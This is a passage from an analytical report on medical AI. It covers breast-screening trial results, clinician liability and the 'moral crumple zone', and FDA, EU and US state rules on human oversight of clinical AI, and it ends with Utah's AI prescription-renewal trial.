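|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the study was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard.

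The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, found at screening or in the interval afterwards, that screening caught, so it rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would have stayed harmless. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the interval. The rest of the extra cancers might have surfaced years later, in which case finding them early may save lives, or they might never have surfaced. The European experts think a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

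A newer version of the software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The software had therefore improved mostly on cancers that radiologists already see, which suggests that further gains must come from the ones they miss.

MASAI can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. Like the Penda studies, it had no group in which the system decided alone. Testing the system alone would require adding a third group of women, in which no radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms, and counting the interval cancers that follow.

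## Who is responsible when a decision is wrong?

Some defenders of clinician control think a clinician must decide so that someone will answer for the outcome. They would object to letting a system read mammograms alone even if a trial found that it did better than radiologists who used it. Parsons and Rodman rest much of their case on this premise about accountability. The premise is hard to judge as it stands, because answering for an outcome can mean explaining the decision, compensating the patient, accepting discipline or correcting the cause.

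### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose nobody recorded the woman's warfarin, so the software gives no warning when a physician signs an order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at the end of a long shift. She receives the drug and has a serious bleed a week later.

The patient will want to know why it happened. The physician can't explain much, because she never considered the drug interaction. The hospital can explain more after checking the medication list and the software's log. But an honest explanation of a choice between two cancer treatments has to include the reasons for accepting more nausea in return for more months of life, and only someone who weighed those reasons can give it. Many patients would also want an apology from the person who advised them, and a letter from the hospital is a poor substitute. So an explanation sometimes has to come from a clinician who decided the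 case, and a clinician who only signed off on the decision can't provide one.

The patient also needs money for her treatment and lost work. Compensating her doesn't require that a clinician made the decision, and hospitals and insurers already pay for much of the harm that doctors cause. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers injuries from medical treatment without requiring patients to prove fault. In most countries, though, a patient has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Taking the clinician out of the decision could therefore leave her with nobody she can successfully sue. That is a serious objection to autonomous use under present law, but legislators could meet it by changing compensation rules.

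Disciplining a careless physician protects her future patients and gives other physicians a reason to take care. A regulator can't discipline software in the same way, but it can withdraw the software, fine the company that sells it, or punish a manager who hid a known fault. Disciplining a physician is fair only if she could reasonably have done better. If nine in ten of her colleagues would have signed the same order in the same conditions, suspending her would protect hardly anyone.

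To prevent another bleed, someone has to find out why the warfarin wasn't on the list. The hospital could import pharmacy records, and the developer could make the software ask about blood thinners before it clears an antibiotic. The physician can do neither, but she can report the problem, though she has less reason to if she expects to be blamed. Reporting is already weak. Slides from the State of Utah list the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events among the gaps in regulating medical AI.

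Only explanation, then, ever requires a clinician who decided the case, and mainly where the decision depended on what matters to the patient.

### The thyroid dilemma

Holding a clinician responsible for the outcome can also distort her decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She sees what looks to her like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she follows the tool, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool is right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

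Suppose 3% of such patients have cancer, given both her view and the tool's. If she biopsies 100 of them, she finds three cancers and does 97 needless biopsies. Overriding the tool for all 100 avoids those needless biopsies but delays three diagnoses. Which is better for patients depends on how much the delay harms them, and many small thyroid cancers grow very slowly.

Her own legal risk is much more one-sided. Few patients sue over a needless biopsy, but any of the three with cancer could sue and cite the record of the software's warning. She therefore has a reason to take the biopsy even when it is worse for her patients. Parsons and Rodman are right that a clinician with something to lose weighs the options differently, but her risk of being sued is a poor guide to what her patient could lose.

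Toro-Tobon argues in *The BMJ* that clinician review moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who become the "final guarantors" of a system's safety while already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the same shift in other industries and called it a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

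One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Much of the blame fell on them, although the control room's design had misled them.

A clinician who signs off many outputs can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a hospital gives a physician an hour a day to approve 120 of a system's outputs. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check 20 and must sign the other 100 almost unread. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases makes six errors in a five-day week. Even if she spots every error in the outputs she checks, she will catch about one of the six, and the other five will reach patients with her signature on them. The developer is largely responsible for the error rate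 and the hospital for the workload, but each patient's record shows only that a physician approved the order.

People can also use the idea of the crumple zone to excuse too much. A physician might have ten minutes for a case and the kidney results on her screen, but sign for nitrofurantoin without looking at them. She is not a crumple zone, because she had effective control and didn't use it.

### How mock jurors judge physicians

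Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to suggest chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

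Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Participants in both studies rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the physician's decision was:

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
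|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But physicians who rejected it also departed from standard care, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreeing with the AI. The bottom two rows are more informative. No group clearly favored physicians who rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one over those who accepted the unusual dose. In the 2020 study, the AI's recommendation offset a fivefold departure from the usual dose.

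The double bind is real, but these ratings don't suggest it is hopeless. In the American ratings, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. By then every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision defensible.

In a study of more than 1,300 mock jurors, people considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Telling these mock jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient.

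The same research group then tested whether the way a radiologist used AI affected how jurors judged a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the AI's result already in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

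The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the care they could see, which is roughly what negligence law requires. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes time but reduces a practice's legal liability. The experiment didn't test whether a second reading finds more bleeds, so a hospital could adopt it and protect its radiologists in court without making patients safer.

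Participants in these experiments read a short case without hearing rival experts or discussing it with other jurors. Most real claims also settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. But the experiments, like real malpractice cases, involve a patient who has already been harmed. When a physician correctly overrides bad advice, there is no injured patient, so no jury credits her for the decision.

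### What clinicians expect

Researchers on the Shared CAIRE project asked British clinicians and people playing their patients whom they would hold responsible. The project's white paper, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), describes mock consultations in which 21 hospital clinicians discussed starting insulin or having a caesarean section. The researchers had written the AI's output in advance and sometimes made it contradict clinical guidance.

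In one study with patient actors, every clinician expected to be liable if the patient came to harm. The actors also named the clinician as liable more often than the patient or the AI, whichever kind of AI support the clinician had used. In one version, the AI talked to the patient and agreed on a plan with them, which the clinician could approve without a consultation. Every clinician given this option asked to see the patient anyway. If clinicians in practice did the same, the system would save them little time.

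When other clinicians reviewed transcripts of the consultations, they held the clinician alone responsible in only 30 of their 67 answers (45%), although the white paper's foreword describes "universal agreement" that the clinician will be liable. Some named the hospital, and others thought it would depend on the harm. The white paper also cites a survey in which only 30% of doctors clearly understood who would be responsible for an AI system's error. Lawton and colleagues think the participants were still right to expect clinicians to be liable, because British product liability law is hard to apply to AI and patients are unlikely to be able to hold its makers liable.

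A clinician who absorbs liability for a system's errors has been called a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer's components. A related risk is "algorithmic deference", in which a clinician follows advice she thinks is second best to protect herself. This differs from ordinary overreliance because she has already noticed the problem, so training her to spot errors wouldn't help.

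Lawton and colleagues infer that clinicians' autonomy is crucial because clinicians will be liable whatever happens. Until the law changes, they want AI to give clinicians information, such as the risk of a complication, but no recommendations. Their principle that blame should match control is good, but a hospital can satisfy it either by giving clinicians more control or by reducing their liability, and the white paper itself favours reforming liability. Clinicians' liability therefore doesn't show that they should make the decisions.

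Withholding recommendations could also harm patients. In Penda's first study, clinical officers in Nairobi made fewer errors when software pointed out problems in their plans, and much of that feedback would be hard to give without recommending anything. The line between information and advice is also not always clear. Few radiologists would read a cancer risk score of 10 out of 10 as neutral, even though it contains no recommendation.

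### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

Some developers already accept liability. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the autonomous eye-screening system LumineticsCore, takes responsibility for the system's output, according to its founder, Michael Abràmoff. In a company statement, he welcomed the AMA's recommendation that developers of autonomous AI do so. This arrangement suits eye screening, where the company controls most of what determines the result. With a language model, an error may also come from the physician's question or the hospital's records, and the developer will reasonably refuse liability for those errors.

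Developer liability can distort advice, just as clinician liability can. Chen and colleagues suspected that fear of lawsuits explained why a Chinese chatbot warned against antibiotics but recommended tests freely. A developer that has to pay for every missed thyroid cancer but not for needless biopsies will set its software to flag more cysts.

Lawton and colleagues propose sharing liability between clinicians and the organisations that design, supply and install a system. Suppose a fault injures ten patients a year, at an average cost of $100,000 each, and the developer could fix it for $200,000. If the clinicians' insurers pay the whole $1 million, the developer saves nothing on compensation by fixing the fault. If the developer has to pay 30%, the fix saves it $300,000 in the first year. Patients shouldn't have to wait while companies argue over percentages, so the hospital could pay them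 first and recover the other parties' shares later. Lawton and colleagues also advise hospitals to demand an indemnity or a loss-sharing agreement before buying software that makes recommendations.

The Cicero Institute's plan for licensing AI would shift some of the cost to patients. Its *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026) proposes limiting non-economic damages, which cover pain and loss of enjoyment rather than medical bills and lost wages, against companies that follow the rules of a state's trial scheme. A retired woman who loses her sight has no wages to lose, so the limit could remove much of her compensation. The institute wants to encourage companies to enter the market, but a state could instead subsidise their insurance, which would leave her claim intact.

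The AMA wants physicians to direct the use of AI, but according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *AMA unveils ethical framework for healthcare AI*, it has also advocated limiting their liability for it. These positions are consistent if physicians are responsible for their own judgement and developers are responsible for faults that physicians couldn't have detected. But the AMA can't easily argue that physicians must decide because they are responsible for the outcome while also asking to reduce that responsibility.

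### Licensing the system

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI. Regulators could then withdraw the licence of a system that causes harm. Suspending a system's licence could work better than disciplining a physician, because it would stop the same fault in every hospital at once. But if 300 hospitals depend on the system, suspension would also disrupt care in all of them, so regulators may hesitate.

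Deciding who should hold the licence is harder. An editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, lists defining the responsible parties as one of the main difficulties. One company may train a language model, another may adapt it for medicine, and a hospital may connect it to incomplete records. Bergman, who works on licensing with Bressman, told Penn LDI that clinical risk arises where an organisation deploys a system, whereas a government review of the model happens earlier. That favours licensing the organisation that runs the service, on condition that it carries enough insurance. Without that condition, the organisation could be disciplined, but an injured patient might receive no compensation.

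The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, but its October 2026 framework for AI agents would let a system gain clinical authority through evidence. Bruce reports that the framework uses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. Tying authority to evidence is sensible and would give developers a reason to run the trials this debate lacks. However, a system that is right in 99% of cases still fails some patients, and evidence of its accuracy doesn't settle who compensates them. Whoever grants a system more authority should also name the organisation that will pay.

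The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has moved from guiding physicians towards setting standards for AI systems. Its 2024 guidelines held physicians accountable for how they use AI and for the results, according to Akin's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024). That approach offers little when no physician is involved. The federation later asked a workgroup to draft recommendations, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). By December it was calling for doctor-level standards for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions, Landi reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026).

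State boards would have to adopt the recommendations, and their strongest power is to revoke a licence, which they can't use against a company that doesn't hold one. Unless legislators give the boards authority over such companies, a board may find it easiest to pursue the physician whose name is attached to the service. That could be fair if she supervises the service closely, but if she only lends it her name, the new standards would leave another clinician to take the blame for errors she had little control over.

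### When a clinician should answer

Responsibility is a reason to leave a decision with the clinician when the patient needs someone to reason through it with her, and the clinician has the authority, information and time to do so. A choice between two cancer treatments usually meets these conditions. The endocrinologist's decision about the cyst can too, if her hospital will defend a careful override that turns out badly. If it won't, the decision is still hers, but she takes a personal risk by overriding the recommendation.

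The argument is much weaker for a routine check of drug interactions, where the patient mostly needs a correct result and compensation if it is wrong. Having a clinician sign off on the check can still be worthwhile if the clinician catches enough errors, but that justification depends on accuracy, which the hospital can measure.

A hospital can check why it pays for a clinician's review by asking what it would do if nobody could sue or discipline her over the result. If it would drop the review and put nothing in its place, it is paying her mainly to take the blame. It would surely keep the review for the cancer treatment. For the physician who approves 120 outputs in an hour and stops one error in six, it might give her more time or spend the money on a better medication list.

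## What the law allows in the United States and Europe

American device law gives software companies a further reason to keep a clinician in the decision, because a system that only advises a clinician can avoid regulation as a medical device. A system that decides alone can't avoid it, but its use is legal if the FDA authorises it, as the agency did for the eye-screening system LumineticsCore in 2018.

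### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA explains how it applies the exemption in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of that document, software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of readings from a sensor.
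2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records, a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional, and its purpose is not to replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the data the software uses. One glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings every few minutes from a sensor under the skin form a pattern. Software that interprets the pattern is a device even if a physician makes every decision.

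Criterion 4 matters most to the debate about assistive use. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show how it reached its recommendation and which data are missing. If it recommends nitrofurantoin, for example, the screen might show the guideline it followed, the patient's latest kidney result, and a note that no pharmacy records were available. A physician could use this information to catch a mistake quickly.

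However, the criterion is about what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it doesn't ask how many wrong recommendations clinicians reject. The software stays exempt even if a physician signs off on its recommendations without reading them.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to the law firm Covington. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, notes that more products can now be sold without the FDA reviewing them first. Covington doesn't regard the revision as a fundamental shift, and the details support that view.

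The bigger change is that the FDA now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to qualify, so a developer might have had to pad the list with inappropriate drugs.

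The FDA has said only that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software. Its reading of the statute hasn't changed, and it could reverse the policy without a new law. It also hasn't explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. Two specialists might disagree about that for a woman on warfarin with a resistant infection. A single answer also gives a hurried physician nothing to compare it with, although a padded list would hardly help either.

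The FDA also changed its reason for regulating software that supports time-critical decisions. In 2022 it held that such software failed criterion 3. It now relies mainly on criterion 4, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The National Law Review reported that the new guidance still tied time-critical use to criterion 3 in at least one place, and the FDA reissued it with a correction on 29 January.

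The outcome for products is much the same as before. The FDA will not regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is a device, as is a sepsis alarm. The new reason is more convincing, because lack of time does make review less effective. But the FDA considers only the urgency of the task, and a physician with forty routine orders may have as little time for each one as a colleague treating a stroke.

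The FDA justifies its concern about urgent decisions partly by the risk of automation bias, or overreliance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticizes the agency for citing only one article on this, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism is fair, but the concern is sound. Jabbour and colleagues, for instance, have since found that clinicians are less accurate when a system gives them wrong advice.

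### Three products under the criteria

The same four criteria treat a drug-interaction adviser for doctors, an image reader and a symptom adviser for patients very differently:

| Criterion | Drug-interaction adviser | Image reader | Symptom adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Fails | Meets it if it uses only the patient's answers |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
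| 3. Advice to a professional | Meets it | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Fails |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Meets it if it shows its sources and the patient's data | Makes no difference to the result | Fails, since no professional is involved |
| **Status** | Exempt | Device | Device |

The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions, if they are based on approved drug labels or other current, peer-reviewed sources. The adviser would probably lose its exemption if it changed an order unless the physician objected, because it would be replacing her judgement. An adviser that preselects another drug for her to sign is harder to classify, because the FDA considers the level of automation but hasn't said how much would end the exemption.

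Software that analyzes medical images counts as a medical device even if a radiologist checks everything it marks. Software that works only from the radiologist's written findings can avoid enforcement, even when it drafts a report with a specific diagnostic recommendation. This distinction is easy to apply but matches risk only roughly, because a wrong diagnosis based on text can hurt a patient as much as one based on an image.

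Decision support aimed at patients generally remains a device, because criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients. Covington notes that drafts of the earlier guidance would have applied the same approach to some consumer decision support, but neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version did. General-purpose chatbots mostly stay outside the rules because device status depends on intended use, and their makers say the chatbots aren't meant to diagnose or treat anyone.

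So a program that warns about the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is exempt if its maker offers it to doctors but counts as a device if its maker offers it to patients. This is true even if both versions use the same rule and the patient's list of tablets is more complete than the doctor's.

Language models that answer clinicians' questions are harder to classify, and Covington points out that the guidance doesn't address them. Such a system can list the papers it cites, which the physician can check, but the list doesn't show how each paper influenced the answer or why the model left others out.

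### When the safeguard is a busy clinician

The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians will review the advice effectively. The least regulated systems therefore depend most on that review, which can fail, as the experiments on wrong advice show. If an exempt adviser made a million recommendations a year, 1% of them were wrong, and clinicians accepted half of the wrong ones, patients would receive 5,000 wrong recommendations a year. Under the exemption, nobody has to show the FDA how often the adviser is wrong or how often clinicians accept its errors before hospitals start using it.

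The criteria limit the risk of this approach by excluding images, sensor readings and urgent decisions, so exempt software tends to do work that a clinician can check and often has time to correct. Authorised devices used assistively also depend on clinicians' review. But a developer can often avoid regulation by addressing the software's advice to a professional and showing the sources, even if the professional rarely reads those sources or the system would do better deciding alone.

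The argument against reviewing every tool before sale is that it would delay useful ones. Critics of the 2022 guidance similarly complained that it held back innovation, and they thought it went beyond the statute. Suppose a tool would prevent 200 injuries a year and cause 50. Delaying it by a year for review would mean 150 more injuries overall. If the review then halved the injuries the tool causes, it would prevent 25 a year and take six years to make up for the delay.

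The calculation reverses if the adviser would cause 250 injuries a year, and nobody can tell whether it would without measuring. A conventional FDA review might not provide that evidence. Most device reviews compare a product with one already on the market, often without a clinical trial, so they seldom show how many errors clinicians catch. For low-risk tools, it would be better to let hospitals start using them and require the developer or the hospital to measure how often staff follow wrong advice. A tool that performs badly could then lose its exemption.

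The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It described the paper as a way to keep up with rapid innovation (FDA, 2026). Under this approach, the FDA would judge a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, and its warning covers rules that are too loose as well as too strict.

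These two measures would describe the risk better than the type of data does, but a system that acts with little independence can still cause great harm if nobody checks it. An assessment of independence should therefore consider what clinicians do in practice, not only what they are allowed to do. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has more than 500 comments, offering conflicting advice, to consider before it decides. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, when states have traditionally decided who may practise medicine.

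### Human oversight in the European Union

Software that is exempt from device regulation in the United States because a clinician can review its advice is regulated in Europe, where the law has no equivalent exemption. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. A medical AI system is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision support, though some low-risk products that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside it.

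Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", their tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it gives recommendations for decisions that people make. Under Article 26, a hospital using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

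This comes close to requiring clinician control, but neither article expressly requires that overseers have enough time. Still, a hospital that gave a physician thirty seconds a case could hardly claim to support her properly. The trial with trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that awareness alone is a weak protection. Technical standards that are not ready yet will largely determine whether "effective" oversight requires measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

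The oversight duty allows oversight to vary with a system's risk and autonomy, so a hospital could supervise an autonomous system through audits and a right to intervene, without a clinician making every decision. European device law already permits some autonomous use. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities and leaves the rest to radiologists. EU data protection law limits decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect a person, with exceptions that include explicit consent.

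None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, blames delays in preparing standards and national assessment systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and set these dates, according to Cooley:

| High-risk systems | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
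| Stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The separately listed uses include emergency patient triage. Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older system for years without the Act's protection against overreliance. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

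Medical AI already has to meet device law, and from August 2028 it will also have to meet the AI Act. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law gives patients equivalent protection. Manufacturers wanted to follow device law alone. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament supported them during the negotiations, but the member states' position prevailed.

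The manufacturers may yet succeed. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would leave very few provisions of the AI Act applying to medical devices, though the firm doesn't consider the reform deregulation. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament will vote on the reform in December 2026. The human-oversight duty could therefore disappear for medical devices before it applies to them.

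In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a similar change, arguing that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, and combining all the checks in one assessment could save money without harming patients. But device law doesn't mention automation bias, so a reform that removes Article 14 should replace it with an equivalent duty.

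### State laws that reserve decisions to people

American states license clinicians and regulate insurers, so they can reserve a decision to a person whatever the FDA thinks of the software. California, Illinois and Texas have done so to different degrees:

| State law | What it reserves or requires | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025 | Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Help to review requests, and approve them |
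| Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they must review and approve treatment plans that AI drafts | Paperwork and other support, but no therapeutic conversations with clients |
| Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025 | Clinicians who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell the patient | Suggest diagnoses and treatments |

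California's law lets health insurers use software alone to approve care but not to refuse it. This makes sense because refusals are the decisions most likely to hurt patients. An insurer that wrongly refuses a scan may leave a cancer undetected, whereas one that wrongly approves it loses money.

The law also requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation, because human review can otherwise be a formality. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay doctors faster. A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on a case could not meet California's standard, but regulators would need the insurer's records to learn how long the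 review took.

Illinois goes much further, barring companies from offering AI therapy to the public. A licensed therapist can't let a chatbot conduct part of the treatment, even with the client's consent. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support. General-purpose chatbots that don't offer therapy probably fall outside it.

A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully, and it protects people who might trust a chatbot in a crisis. But it applies no matter how well a particular system works. In a randomised trial of 210 adults, published by Michael Heinz and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among people who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't justify leaving patients alone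 with such a system. But for someone who would otherwise wait months for a therapist, Illinois has ruled out an option that may be better than nothing.

Texas lets clinicians use AI for diagnosis and makes them responsible for reviewing its output. This law is the easiest of the three to combine with new technology, but like the federal exemption, it relies entirely on the clinician's review. Telling patients that a physician used AI lets them ask about it but doesn't give the physician more time for this review.

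### Federal bills on AI prescribing

US federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed to prescribe the drug. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would let AI count as such a practitioner. The AI would qualify only if the state authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

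The bill would therefore remove a federal obstacle to AI prescribing but leave each state to decide whether to allow it, while the FDA assessed the product. This division of work is sensible, but the bill doesn't set a standard of evidence, such as performing at least as well as usual care, or establish who would compensate a patient harmed by a bad prescription.

Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023, but it didn't become law. The current bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Utah has already waived some of its own rules so that companies can try AI prescribing there.

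## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers the public's health questions, would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions. Patients use the system directly, and the plan is to loosen physicians' review in stages until they check only a sample of its renewals.

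Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run trials like this one. The office can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company in return for safeguards and data. Two earlier agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

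### What Utah agreed to

Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the programme went live in December (Deseret News, 2026). The terms are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the signed version despite its title. Utah's licensing division promised not to treat the system's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a physician merely because a renewal names her as the prescriber, provided she had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient keeps the right to sue.

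Utah can't waive the federal bar on AI prescribing, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match and searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for more recent prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a different dose, a Utah physician takes over. Otherwise the system asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to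 a physician. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The system may renew only the drugs listed in the agreement. The list has 192 entries, although press reports usually give the number as 191. It includes common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives. It also includes two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not the older drug warfarin. The system may not handle controlled substances such as opioids, start a new drug or change a patient's treatment.

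Under the agreement, physicians' review loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Some accounts differ. Dinsmore, for example, applies the figure of 250 to each class of drug and has random sampling follow directly.

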